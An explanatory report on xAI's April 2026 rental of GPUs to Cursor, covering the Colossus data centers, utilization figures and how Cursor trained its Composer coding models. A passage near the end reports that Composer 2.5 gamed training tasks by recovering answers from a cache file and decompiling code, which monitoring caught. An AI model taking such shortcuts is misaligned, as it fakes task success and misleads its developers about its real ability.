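# xAI's supply of GPUs to Cursor in April 2026: the reports, the rent and the partnership

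## What was reported in April 2026

In mid-April 2026 Grace Kay of Business Insider reported that Cursor, a startup that makes an AI coding tool, planned to train its next model on tens of thousands of chips belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. The model was Composer 2.5, the latest in Cursor's own family of coding models. The chips were graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. AI companies use GPUs both to train models and to run them.

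xAI had built up its stock of GPUs to develop Grok, its own model and chatbot, and the Cursor plan was the first publicly known case of it renting them to another AI developer. Less than a week later, on April 21, xAI's parent company SpaceX announced that it was working with Cursor and had an option to buy the startup for $60 billion. For about six days, then, the arrangement looked like a plain rental of computing power, and much of the early commentary comes from those six days.

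### The Business Insider report

Articles that retold Kay's story date it to April 15 or April 16. Doolpa's *xAI to Supply Tens of Thousands of GPUs to Cursor* (2026), one of the more detailed retellings, gives April 15. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026), published on April 22, dates the story only to "last week", which fits either day. April 15 is the better guess, since a retelling could easily give a later date than the original but is unlikely to give an earlier one.

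The report named the customer, the supplier and the model, but gave only a rough number of GPUs. Neither Doolpa nor SiliconANGLE names a person behind the claim or carries a comment on it from either company, so until April 21 the only evidence for the plan came from unnamed sources. Rent is the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours and the hourly price. The report didn't include the price or the length of the rental, and "tens of thousands" of GPUs could mean 20,000 or 90,000. It also didn't specify the type of GPU, which matters because a newer chip can do the work of several older ones and rents for more.

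Doolpa's retelling described the deal as a commercial rental with no equity attached, and added that training at this scale typically takes several weeks. It gave no source for either statement, and its description of the deal looked wrong within a week. GMT8 Press' *Transitioning computing power services provider to generate revenue* gave the number of GPUs as "thousands", probably by mistake, while the other accounts gave tens of thousands. The accounts also differ on how far the deal had progressed. Doolpa wrote that the two companies had agreed, GMT8 Press that xAI was planning to provide the chips, and Beeble that xAI was "reportedly finalizing" the arrangement. It is unclear whether anyone had signed a contract by April 15.

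Both companies issued statements with the April 21 announcement. Cursor wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute", or short of computing power, and that it would now use xAI's infrastructure. Its post gives no price or number of GPUs and does not mention Composer 2.5. SpaceX's post, which The American Bazaar reproduced, described the size of xAI's whole system but not Cursor's share of it. The companies have therefore confirmed that Cursor was to train on xAI's machines, but not Business Insider's figure of "tens of thousands" of GPUs.

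### The companies

Musk and eleven others started xAI in 2023. By January 2026 it had raised $42.7 billion and had 4,610 employees, according to a profile by Zou for Contrary Research. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought it in February 2026. The unit has since rebranded, first as SpaceXAI and then as SpaceXSI, the name on its website by October (SpaceXSI, *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network*, 2026).

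The merger was much of the reason the Cursor story interested investors. Babu reported for Reuters, in *SpaceX Holds Option to Buy AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion*, that SpaceX was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation of close to $1.75 trillion. xAI's heavy losses would now appear in SpaceX's accounts. GMT8 Press saw the rental as a new source of income that might calm some of the investors who disliked the merger.

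xAI's data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, go by the name Colossus. Doolpa and GMT8 Press both put the system at about 200,000 GPUs in April, with plans for a million. By May the figure for the first site alone was more than 220,000 GPUs drawing over 300 megawatts, according to joinalphabytes, in *The New Power Triangle Shaping AI Compute*. SpaceX's April 21 post used a much larger number, a "million H100 equivalent Colossus training supercomputer".

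The H100 was Nvidia's leading data center chip until 2024, and an H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one newer chip counts as more than one H100. That explains part of the difference between the two figures but probably not all of it. For 200,000 chips to equal a million H100s, they would have to average five times the computing power of an H100, which is unlikely because some were older chips. SpaceX's figure presumably also includes Colossus II, the newer and larger site. Cursor's "tens of thousands" could be between a tenth and nearly half of the 200,000 physical chips.

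Cursor is made by Anysphere, though almost everyone calls the company Cursor too. Programmers use it to write and edit code with AI models, and can choose among Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Cursor's own Composer. According to Doolpa, Cursor had 2 million users in early 2026, more than a million of them paying. By February its annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions over twelve months, had reached $2 billion. GMT8 Press, citing insiders, reported that this figure had doubled in three months and that about 60% of the revenue came from business customers.

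Investors had been raising Cursor's valuation just as fast. The American Bazaar lists valuations of $2.5 billion in January 2025, $9 billion that May and $29.3 billion that November. It also describes Cursor's awkward position of reselling models from Anthropic and OpenAI while both were marketing their own coding tools.

### How GPU rental works

In a GPU rental, the owner keeps the chips and sells time on them. The owner houses, cools and networks the machines and replaces the ones that fail. It normally also pays for electricity and recovers that cost through the price. The renter connects remotely, loads its own software and data, and keeps the model it trains. In colocation, another common arrangement, customers install their own chips in someone else's building and pay for space and power, but nobody has described the Cursor deal that way. How xAI and Cursor divided the costs is not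 public.

xAI carries those costs on a large scale. For Colossus II it went as far as lining up generating capacity from outside suppliers at short notice, which put more than a gigawatt within its reach, as SemiAnalysis described. An owner in that position has already paid for the chips and committed itself to much of the power. If some of the chips would otherwise sit idle, almost any rent above the extra electricity and staff time leaves it better off than before. That is a much lower bar than earning back what the chips cost.

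GPU rental is usually priced by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. Running continuously for 30 days, a cluster of 20,000 GPUs uses 14.4 million GPU-hours, and one of 50,000 uses 36 million. A renter whose software leaves the chips idle half the time still pays the full bill. (xAI's own training reportedly used its GPUs at only about 11% of capacity.) An hour on the same chip can therefore be worth more to one company than to another, depending on how well their engineers keep it busy.

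Rentals also differ in how firmly the customer commits. On-demand customers rent a few machines by the hour and can return them at any time, but they pay a higher hourly price and may find none available when they need them. Customers who reserve GPUs commit to a set number for weeks, months or years, and pay whether or not they use them.

Training a large model practically requires reserving GPUs. They split one enormous calculation and continually exchange results, so they need to be close together on a very fast network and available at the same time. A group of 20,000 GPUs would work much less well spread across forty data centers than in one.

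Blocks of that size were hard to find in April 2026. The Information reported on April 24 that Microsoft and other cloud providers were directing GPUs to their own teams and biggest customers, while smaller firms competed for the rest at higher prices. Even well-funded startups were struggling to get enough. Cursor could have gone to a neocloud, a company such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out GPUs, but it would have competed there with much larger buyers. xAI was unusual because it already had a very large cluster running and was willing to let others use some of it.

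### From the hires to the option

In March, before the GPU report, xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg away from Cursor, where they had jointly led product engineering.

- March 11: Musk tells a conference that xAI is "currently behind on coding" and that he expects it to catch up with its rivals and pass them by the middle of the year.
- March 12: Milich and Ginsberg announce that they are leaving Cursor for xAI and SpaceX, by the dating in FinTech Weekly's *The Two Engineers Who Scaled Cursor to $2 Billion*.
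- March 19: Cursor releases Composer 2.
- April 15: Business Insider reports the plan to train Composer 2.5 on xAI's GPUs.
- April 17: TechCrunch reports that Cursor is in talks to raise more than $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion. CNBC has a similar story two days later.
- April 21: SpaceX announces the partnership and the option. Cursor drops the funding round, according to Bloomberg.

The American Bazaar puts the two departures in February, which is almost certainly a mistake. Business Today's *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* (2026), published on March 13, reports the move as new and notes that both men had confirmed it on X. Babu's Reuters story also dates their announcement to March.

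Erin Woo and Theo Wayt of The Information broke the news of the hires, which they described as part of an effort to catch up in coding. They wrote that both men would report directly to Musk. xAI badly needed senior people. Business Today counted only two of Musk's eleven co-founders still in place once the latest departures took effect, and Musk was publicly apologizing to candidates the company had rejected in earlier years.

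Two people who knew Cursor's product from the inside went to work for Musk about five weeks before Cursor was reportedly planning to train on Musk's chips. They may well have made the introduction easier, but no one has reported that they took part in the talks. The hires also make sense without a deal in view, because a company that is behind in coding would want to recruit from a leader in coding tools. Cursor (2026) later dated the start of the acquisition process to April, after the hires.

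### First reactions

Most of the early comment came from people posting on X, and Doolpa collected much of it. One common reading was that xAI was becoming a neocloud. The account @charlesd353 wrote of "xAI turning into CoreWeave", and another, Muskonomy, saw a shift from only building models to also selling cloud computing. On April 15 a single customer was weak evidence for this, and xAI had not said whether Cursor was a one-off. The idea became more plausible in May, when SpaceX agreed to supply computing power to Anthropic. Martin Peers then asked in *Elon Musk's xAI Is Becoming a Cloud Firm* whether xAI was the next CoreWeave.

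Chris Hayduk drew a harsher conclusion, that xAI seemed to be "dropping out of the frontier model race just as Meta jumps in". The argument has some force, because Musk had said that xAI's edge would come from having more computing power than its rivals, and a company that believes this would not readily give up tens of thousands of GPUs. After the option announcement, Peers wrote in *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI* that the deal raised new questions about the health of xAI and complicated Musk's pitch to investors in the SpaceX listing.

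Alderson offered a milder explanation later, when xAI's rentals had grown well beyond Cursor. He thought the rentals looked like "a serious retreat" from the front rank, but he also allowed that xAI might have built for more Grok users than it got, and was earning money from the spare capacity while it kept training models. The second explanation fits later events somewhat better, at least on the question of whether xAI was dropping out, because xAI kept making models. In August it released Grok 4.6, which Cursor called an early look at what the two companies could build together. The release alone does not show whether Grok was still competitive with the best models.

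Ed Zitron, a writer and critic of the AI industry, and Christoffer Bjelke both speculated that the GPU deal might lead to xAI buying Cursor. Doolpa reasonably doubted this, because a startup about to raise money at a $50 billion valuation did not look like one about to sell itself. Zitron and Bjelke were right. On April 21, SpaceX announced an option to buy Cursor for $10 billion more than that valuation, and the purchase closed on August 14. By December the product had been renamed Grok Build, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

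## Why xAI had GPUs to offer

By the end of March 2026, two weeks before the Cursor report, xAI had more than three times as much computing hardware installed as a year earlier. How much of it was unused is not publicly known. People trying to explain the surplus often cited a 90% fall in one measure of Grok's traffic and a utilization rate of 11%, but both figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

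### How large Colossus was

xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 2024 inside an existing factory in Memphis. It had 100,000 H100s and took 122 days to build, according to Kennedy, in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, an account of a tour that the server maker Supermicro sponsored. That November xAI announced that it would double the site, as Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* records. By September 2025 the site held roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s (an H200 is an H100 with more memory) and about 30,000 GB200s, from Nvidia's next generation. Those estimates are from Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The "200,000 GPUs" that news articles were still giving in April 2026 is therefore an old figure for one site.

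Most of the later growth was at Colossus II. xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis in March 2025, and by late August Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers there, enough to cool about 110,000 GB200s. By their estimate, xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. They warned that a data center is usually ready some time before the GPUs inside it are running.

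The official figures are in units of power. SpaceX's S-1, the prospectus filed on May 20, 2026, reports a "nameplate compute draw" of 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024, 0.8 at the end of 2025 and 1 on March 31, 2026. This is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each one needs. The *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus from June 1, adds that the measure does not represent actual power consumption or utilization, so installed GPUs count in full even before they are switched on. The *DRS*, a confidential draft from March 30, gave only 0.7 gigawatts for the two sites. That figure is probably older, since most of the draft's operating figures date from December, but the S-1 gives 0.8 even for December.

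Dividing a gigawatt by the power per chip gives a rough number of chips. The amended prospectus uses 1.3 kilowatts per H100, and the SemiAnalysis cooling estimate implies about 1.8 kilowatts per GB200. The table assumes that all the chips at Colossus II are of the newer generation and that each counts as two H100s.

| Part of the fleet | GPUs | Power per GPU | Total power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
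| Colossus, H100 and H200 | 200,000 | 1.3 kW | 260 MW | 200,000 |
| Colossus, GB200 | 30,000 | 1.8 kW | 54 MW | 60,000 |
| Colossus II | about 380,000 | 1.8 kW | about 686 MW | about 760,000 |
| Both sites | about 610,000 | | about 1,000 MW | about 1 million |

This method is crude, and the total could easily be off by 50,000 GPUs in either direction. But it matches SpaceX's "million H100 equivalent", and for the 0.8 gigawatts of December 2025 it gives 500,000 GPUs, the number The Information gave for xAI's fleet. So the figures mostly agree after accounting for what each one counts. An exception is the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), who still put Colossus at 100,000 H100s on the day of the option announcement.

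The million H100-equivalents measure computing power, whereas the planned total of a million GPUs may have been a count of physical chips. If so, xAI was only about 60% of the way there. A million GPUs would need about 1.7 gigawatts at the same power per chip as xAI's existing ones. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected xAI's main turbine supplier to have 1.1 gigawatts running for it by mid-2027, and thought xAI would probably order enough to pass 1.5 gigawatts.

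The "tens of thousands" of GPUs in the Cursor deal are somewhere between 3% and 15% of the larger fleet of 610,000, a much smaller share than when the usual comparison was with 200,000.

### Demand for Grok

Tunguz's evidence that Grok had lost customers came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach models from many companies through one account. In late 2025, xAI's models reached nearly 6 trillion tokens a week there, rivaling Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. By April 2026, xAI's weekly total had fallen to 0.6 trillion, which Tunguz attributed to competition from Chinese and American model makers.

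OpenRouter's figures, however, leave out the Grok app, Grok's use inside X, companies that buy directly from xAI, and all of xAI's training. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so traffic there probably swings more than demand elsewhere.

The number of GPUs freed also depends on the model, because a large model needs far more computing per token than a small one. If one GPU handled 1,000 tokens a second, a figure used only for illustration, losing 5.4 trillion tokens a week would free about 9,000 GPUs, or less than 2% of the fleet. The number would be higher for a much slower model, but the fall in tokens on OpenRouter alone is unlikely to account for tens of thousands of spare GPUs.

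SpaceX, however, reported that the number of people using Grok's AI features at least once a month rose from 89 million in December to 117 million in March, and that paid Grok subscriptions rose from about 0.9 million to 1.9 million. The subscription comparison is somewhat flattering because the March count includes SuperGrok Lite, a basic tier that does not appear in the December count. SpaceX also reported that Grok's image and video generator was producing about 10 billion images and more than 2 billion videos a month, and video in particular takes a lot of computing power.

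Consumer use was therefore growing while at least one important group of developers was leaving. Coding was a particular weakness. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were better. Some of xAI's own staff were coding with Anthropic's Claude. These accounts are anonymous and the number of people involved is unknown, but employees of Musk's companies had more reason than most to use Grok.

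Weakness in coding affects how many of the GPUs are used, because coding tools repeatedly send models long inputs. SpaceX describes AI-assisted coding as a source of "sustained inference demand" (inference is the running of a finished model). A coding customer can keep far more hardware busy than someone who occasionally asks Grok a question on X. So although the user count grew by 31% in a quarter, a lot of the rapidly expanding fleet could still have been idle.

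### What 11% utilization means

A person who had seen the data in an internal xAI memo told The Information that the company's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) had been around 11% in recent weeks. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* describes what is apparently the same memo, written by Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had taken over as xAI's president. Nicolls called the training performance "embarrassingly low". GMT8 Press puts the usual industry range at 35% to 45%. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that exceeding even 40% was hard, but that 11% was appalling.

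MFU compares the useful calculation that a cluster does with the most it could do in theory:

MFU = useful training operations per second ÷ (number of GPUs × peak operations per second of one GPU)

The useful operations are those the training strictly requires. For a standard language model, that is about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text. Work that the cluster repeats after a crash does not count.

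A cluster of 10,000 GPUs that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second has a combined peak of 10¹⁹ operations a second. It delivers 1.1 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second at 11% MFU and 4 × 10¹⁸ at 40%. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 105 days at 11% MFU and 29 days at 40%.

The 11% figure is an MFU, which measures how well busy chips are used, not how many are switched on. In the example above, all 10,000 GPUs are at work for all 105 days, and no one else can use them. They lose time in small pieces, waiting for data from memory or from one another, or for engineers to restart the job after a fault. Many readers took the figure to mean that 89% of xAI's chips were idle. Wccftech's headline, *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, invites that reading, and Digital Citizen's *xAI reportedly uses only a small part of its huge NVIDIA GPU* turned the figure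 into "the equivalent of about 60,000 GPUs". On that reading, Google, whose MFU Wccftech puts at 46%, would have more than half of its chips turned off.

The 11% figure may still partly reflect idle GPUs. The Information explains that researchers run a training job, then use fewer GPUs while they study the results and decide what to try next. If the memo's figure was an average that included those quiet periods, they would have lowered it. How xAI calculated the figure isn't public, and the number of free GPUs can't be worked out from it.

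A landlord charges the same rent for its GPUs whatever the tenant's MFU. Renting 10,000 GPUs for 30 days comes to 7.2 million GPU-hours whether the tenant runs them at 11% or 40% MFU. The tenant bears the cost of inefficiency, because the training run in the example would take about 25 million GPU-hours at 11% but only 7 million at 40%.

This gives xAI and a more efficient tenant a reason to trade. At those two rates, an hour on the same GPU would produce 3.6 times as much training for the tenant as for xAI, so the tenant could pay more than the hour was worth to xAI and still gain. No figure for Cursor's MFU is public. Whether Cursor could do better also depends on why xAI's MFU was low, because Cursor would bring its own training software but would have to use xAI's network and chips.

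Wccftech blames immature software, while Tom's Hardware blames the mix of chip types at the first Colossus site, which made it a poor fit for training Grok. When GPUs share one calculation, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones, but the resulting loss looks too small to be the whole explanation. If 30,000 newer chips worked at half speed to keep pace with 200,000 older ones, the site would lose about 12% of its peak, enough to lower MFU from 40% to 35%. Software was probably the larger problem, though the two causes may overlap because mixed hardware also makes good software harder to write.

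### Why some of the fleet was spare

Inefficient software leaves a company with fewer spare GPUs, because a fixed amount of training takes 3.6 times as many at 11% efficiency as at 40%. Making the software more efficient could free some. Nicolls planned to improve performance significantly within two months, according to Business Insider, and Wccftech reports a target of 50%. If xAI had 200,000 GPUs in training at 11%, reaching even 40% would let it do the same work on 55,000. But AI companies usually use such gains to train larger models, and the improvement had not yet happened when xAI was arranging to supply Cursor.

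The departures fit the timing better. Business Insider reported that eight of the engineers who founded xAI with Musk left between January and April, including Manuel Kroiss, who led the coding model, and Toby Pohlen, who helped lead an AI agent project called Macrohard. xAI also shed dozens of other employees after February and cut parts of the Macrohard and image teams. The new head of pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of making a model, had been at the company for about a month. Fewer researchers run fewer experiments, and a team in that state may not be ready to start a job across hundreds of thousands of GPUs. This is only an inference, since nobody has reported that any particular chips fell idle because someone left.

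The explanation with the most evidence is that xAI built ahead of need. SpaceX reported that in the first three months of 2026, xAI added about 0.2 gigawatts, or roughly 110,000 of the newer GPUs, and the AI segment's capital spending reached $7.7 billion. Data centers come online in large blocks, and demand from customers and research projects rarely grows at the same pace. Data Center Frontier had described xAI's approach as "if you build it, they will come". xAI also built unusually fast. The first cluster at Colossus II took 91 days, against an industry norm of about two years for a much smaller site. The March draft put the construction cost, excluding GPUs, at $2.7 million per megawatt, less than a quarter of SpaceX's industry benchmark.

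Weak demand is partly the same explanation as excess GPUs, since both describe a gap between xAI's capacity and Grok's use. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the first site may have had more capacity than Grok's users required. But consumer use kept pace in early 2026, when Grok's monthly users rose by 31% in the first quarter and installed power rose by about 25%. Any shortfall in demand was more likely among developers, where Grok's weakness in coding hurt it, or left over from 2025, when installed power more than doubled.

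SpaceX directly addressed xAI's spare GPUs in its prospectus, though in connection with Anthropic, a later and much larger customer. In the May version, SpaceX said that renting allowed it to "monetize unused compute capacity" while keeping the ability to take the capacity back for its own projects. In the June amendment, it changed this to "a portion of the compute capacity", perhaps because "unused" sounded bad to investors. Elsewhere in the amended text, SpaceX still described plans to sell its "excess capacity" to a limited number of outsiders. Musk's best-known comment from this period, made in March, was that xAI "was not built right first time around", but he was talking about the company as a whole and did not mention spare GPUs.

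SpaceX also said it had enough computing power left for its own models and was training the next one, Grok 5, at Colossus II. That is easier to believe for the Cursor deal than for the later Anthropic agreements, which covered about 325,000 GPUs, more than half of the fleet as estimated above. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* described the agreements as "monetizing dormant capacity", and it is hard to see how xAI could have promised so many GPUs within weeks if its own models had been using them all. Still, the agreements do not prove that all of those chips were idle in April, since xAI could have moved or postponed some of its own work for a good enough price.

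In its accounts, SpaceX lists higher cloud computing costs among the main reasons for the AI segment's larger loss in the first quarter of 2026. If that means computing power bought from other providers, xAI was still renting GPUs shortly before it began renting out its own, which complicates the idea that it had too much hardware. It may have been renting them under contracts it had signed before Colossus II was ready.

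## What Cursor needed the GPUs for and what it trained

Cursor wanted to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI, which sold it the models behind much of its product while competing with it for the same programmers. It therefore trained its own models, and by April 2026 it was short of GPUs for the next ones. Composer 2.5, the model in the Business Insider report, came out on May 18 and probably used xAI's machines for only part of its training. Cursor and xAI also trained a larger model together, which needed far more computing and was almost certainly the one they released in July as Grok 4.5.

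### Buying models from competitors

When a programmer picks Claude or GPT inside Cursor, Cursor sends the request to Anthropic or OpenAI and pays for the tokens that the model reads and writes. Both suppliers also compete with Cursor through their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. According to *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, this dependence gave the two suppliers influence over Cursor's costs and how soon it could offer users something better.

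It also held down Cursor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Most software companies spend very little to serve an extra user, but Cursor paid for every extra request to an outside model, so its revenue could grow quickly without the business becoming more profitable per dollar of sales. IDC gave no figure for the margin, and it is hard to say how serious the problem was.

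*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports the average cost of a coding task as measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A task cost $4.14 with Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting in Claude Code, and $0.44 with the fast version of Composer 2.5 in Cursor. At those prices, the $20 a month that Cursor charges for its cheapest paid plan would cover about five tasks with Opus or 45 with Composer. The comparison somewhat overstates Composer's advantage, since the highest setting is the most expensive way to use Opus and Cursor may have had a discount on Opus. But the $0.44 is based on what Cursor charges for Composer, and running the model may cost Cursor less.

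A company with its own model pays for the hardware that runs it but not for a supplier's profit, and it can decide when to release the next version. But programmers can switch models from a menu, so Composer would save Cursor money only if it was good enough for them to choose it over Claude or GPT.

### From Composer 1 to Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 1 on October 29, 2025. In *Composer*, the programmer and blogger Willison noted that the model was built for speed and that he could find no way to use it outside Cursor. Cursor (2025) published scores from an internal test, but it grouped competing models into classes and showed only the best of each class, which made Composer 1 hard for outsiders to judge.

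In pretraining, a language model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text. Cursor skipped this stage. Federico Cassano, a researcher there, said on Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company took an open model and trained it further because that was the quickest way to get something useful to customers.

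Much of the added training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. Cursor's research team described the procedure in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The system picks a coding problem and lets several copies of the model attempt it, each in its own virtual machine with the tools that Cursor's users have. A copy may read files, edit them and run tests hundreds of times before it finishes. The system then scores each attempt and compares it with the others:

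advantage of an attempt = its score − the average score of the group

Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely if they come from attempts with a negative one. If two of four attempts succeed and score 1 while the other two score 0, the average is 0.5, so the successful attempts have an advantage of +0.5 and the failed ones −0.5. If all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As the model improves, it therefore needs harder problems, which usually take longer attempts, so the demand for GPUs rises.

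For Composer 1.5, in February 2026, Cursor increased reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model. According to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), a guide from a marketing agency, the training after pretraining used more computing than pretraining had. The score on CursorBench, a test that Cursor builds from its own engineers' work, rose from 38.0 to 44.2, a modest gain for that much more reinforcement learning.

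Composer 2, released in March, added a stage of continued pretraining. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot had put online for anyone to download. Kimi has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on any one token, a design called a mixture of experts, so it takes much less computation to run than its size suggests. Cursor trained Kimi further to predict the next token in text that was mostly code. Most of this training used passages of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase went up to 256,000, so that the model could process more of a large program at once, and a brief one used examples of specific coding tasks. Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning.

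During continued pretraining, the model's prediction error on Cursor's own code fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of training:

error ≈ a − b × log(training)

Here a and b are constants. Under this rule, if doubling the training lowers the error by a certain amount, lowering it by the same amount again takes another doubling. Cursor also gave a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions with a lower prediction error scored higher afterwards. Three versions of one small model are not much evidence, but they support the idea that more computing early in training still improves the final model.

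| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

These scores are from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. SWE-bench Multilingual consists mainly of isolated bug fixes in public projects, and Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line tasks. Composer 2 improved most over Kimi on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, which runs inside the software that Composer was trained to use. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual almost disappears if Kimi's score is replaced with the 73.0 that Moonshot reported using its own setup. Still, Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9.

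Both the average result and the best of several tries rose throughout the training of Composer 2, so Cursor saw no sign of a limit to reinforcement learning, at least on its own tasks. Cursor tracked both measures because some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to reliably find answers it could already reach on a lucky try, in which case extra computing would soon stop helping.

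On April 21, while announcing a deal for more computing, Cursor wrote that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and that each increase in computing had made its models meaningfully more capable. The scores broadly fit this claim, but Cursor had also changed its data and methods between versions, so computing can't account for all of the improvement.

Cursor already had some of Nvidia's newest chips, B300s, and used them for the continued pretraining of Composer 2. The whole training job used GPUs in three regions, and a company called Fireworks AI ran the copies of the model that attempted the problems. Reinforcement learning can be spread out like this because the copies work separately. Pretraining a large new model requires GPUs that are close together, which Colossus could provide and Cursor's existing arrangement probably couldn't.

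### Composer 2.5 and Colossus II

Business Insider had reported that Cursor would train Composer 2.5 on tens of thousands of xAI's GPUs. In its release post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor wrote that it had used the same checkpoint (saved copy) of the Kimi model as for Composer 2, but did not say where it had done the new training. It mentioned Colossus II only in connection with the larger model it was developing with xAI.

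Musk described Composer 2.5 as "partially trained on Colossus 2". Some commentators wrote instead that Cursor had trained it on its existing stack. They may have misread Cursor's post, which uses "training stack" to mean software and methods and never mentions the hardware. IDC wrote in June, without giving a source, that the two companies had already been training Composer together on Colossus.

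Musk was in a position to know who was using his data center. He also had a reason to advertise the partnership, because SpaceX filed its prospectus two days after the release, but an advertisement would probably have used a stronger word than "partially".

The way Cursor trains its models also makes his account plausible. During reinforcement learning for Composer 2, the main cluster sent each model update to distant data centers through ordinary cloud storage. Each update contained only the changes, a few gigabytes even for a model with a trillion parameters, so GPUs in Memphis could have joined in without a special network connection. Cursor had also written its training software for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B300 and the GB200, which made Colossus II, with its newer chips, the natural site to use.

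The best evidence against Musk's version is Cursor's July forum post *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, which calls Grok 4.5 "our first model trained with SpaceXAI". Taken strictly, that means Composer 2.5 wasn't trained with SpaceXAI. But both statements would be true if Cursor used xAI's machines for Composer 2.5 without working with xAI's researchers on it. Musk's version is probably right, though nobody has published what share of the training took place in Memphis.

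Cursor cannot have done all of Composer 2.5's training on xAI's GPUs unless the work went very fast. Only 27 days passed between the partnership announcement and the model's release, and Cursor must have spent some of them testing. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor attributed 85% of the model's computing to its own additional training and reinforcement learning. The other 15% is most likely Moonshot's original training of Kimi. If so, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much computing as Moonshot (85 ÷ 15).

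This allows a rough estimate of how many GPUs Composer 2.5 needed. Suppose Moonshot trained Kimi on 15 trillion tokens, a round number chosen only to show the scale, and each GPU delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example of a cluster at 40% MFU.

- Moonshot's training: 6 × 32 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations
- Cursor's training: 5.7 × 2.9 × 10²⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations
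- GPU time for Cursor's training: about 11 million GPU-hours

A cluster of 20,000 GPUs would take a little over three weeks to do that much work. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, because Blackwell chips are faster than the GPU in the example and reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. But it means that "tens of thousands" of GPUs was a sensible number for a model like Composer 2.5, even though Cursor was only adding to an existing model.

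Much of the extra computing went into training on harder tasks. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic (software-generated) tasks as it had for Composer 2, because the model was solving most of the old ones. In one type, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it, with the program's own tests used to check the result. Composer 2.5 sometimes found shortcuts. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to recover what it was supposed to write. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring software.

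Cursor also changed how the model learns from mistakes. One failed tool call among hundreds barely affects the final score of an attempt, so training on that score does little to teach the model to avoid similar failures. Cursor therefore inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and looked at how it changed the model's choice. It then trained the model to make the better choice without the hint.

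Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, six points more than Composer 2. On a newer version of CursorBench it scored 63.2%, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8% and GPT-5.5 at 64.3%, both at their highest settings. It beat both models at their default settings. In Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, Composer 2.5 scored 63, behind GPT-5.5 in Codex at 65 and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code at 67. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer finished tasks in 6.7 minutes on average, compared with 17.7 minutes for the newer Opus 4.8 at its highest setting.

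Cursor charged $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written for Composer 2.5, or $3 and $15 for the faster default version. So for everyday coding, it now had a model close to the best and much cheaper to use. But Composer 2.5 was still built on Kimi, which Moonshot had pretrained. Moonshot could not withdraw Kimi once Cursor had downloaded it, but Cursor had no say in what Moonshot trained next or whether Moonshot would release it.

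### The jointly trained models

In the Composer 2.5 post, Cursor announced that it was training "a significantly larger model from scratch" with xAI, using "10x more total compute". This would give Cursor its first base model that did not come from another company. Cursor didn't say what the tenfold increase was measured against, but it was probably Composer 2.5.

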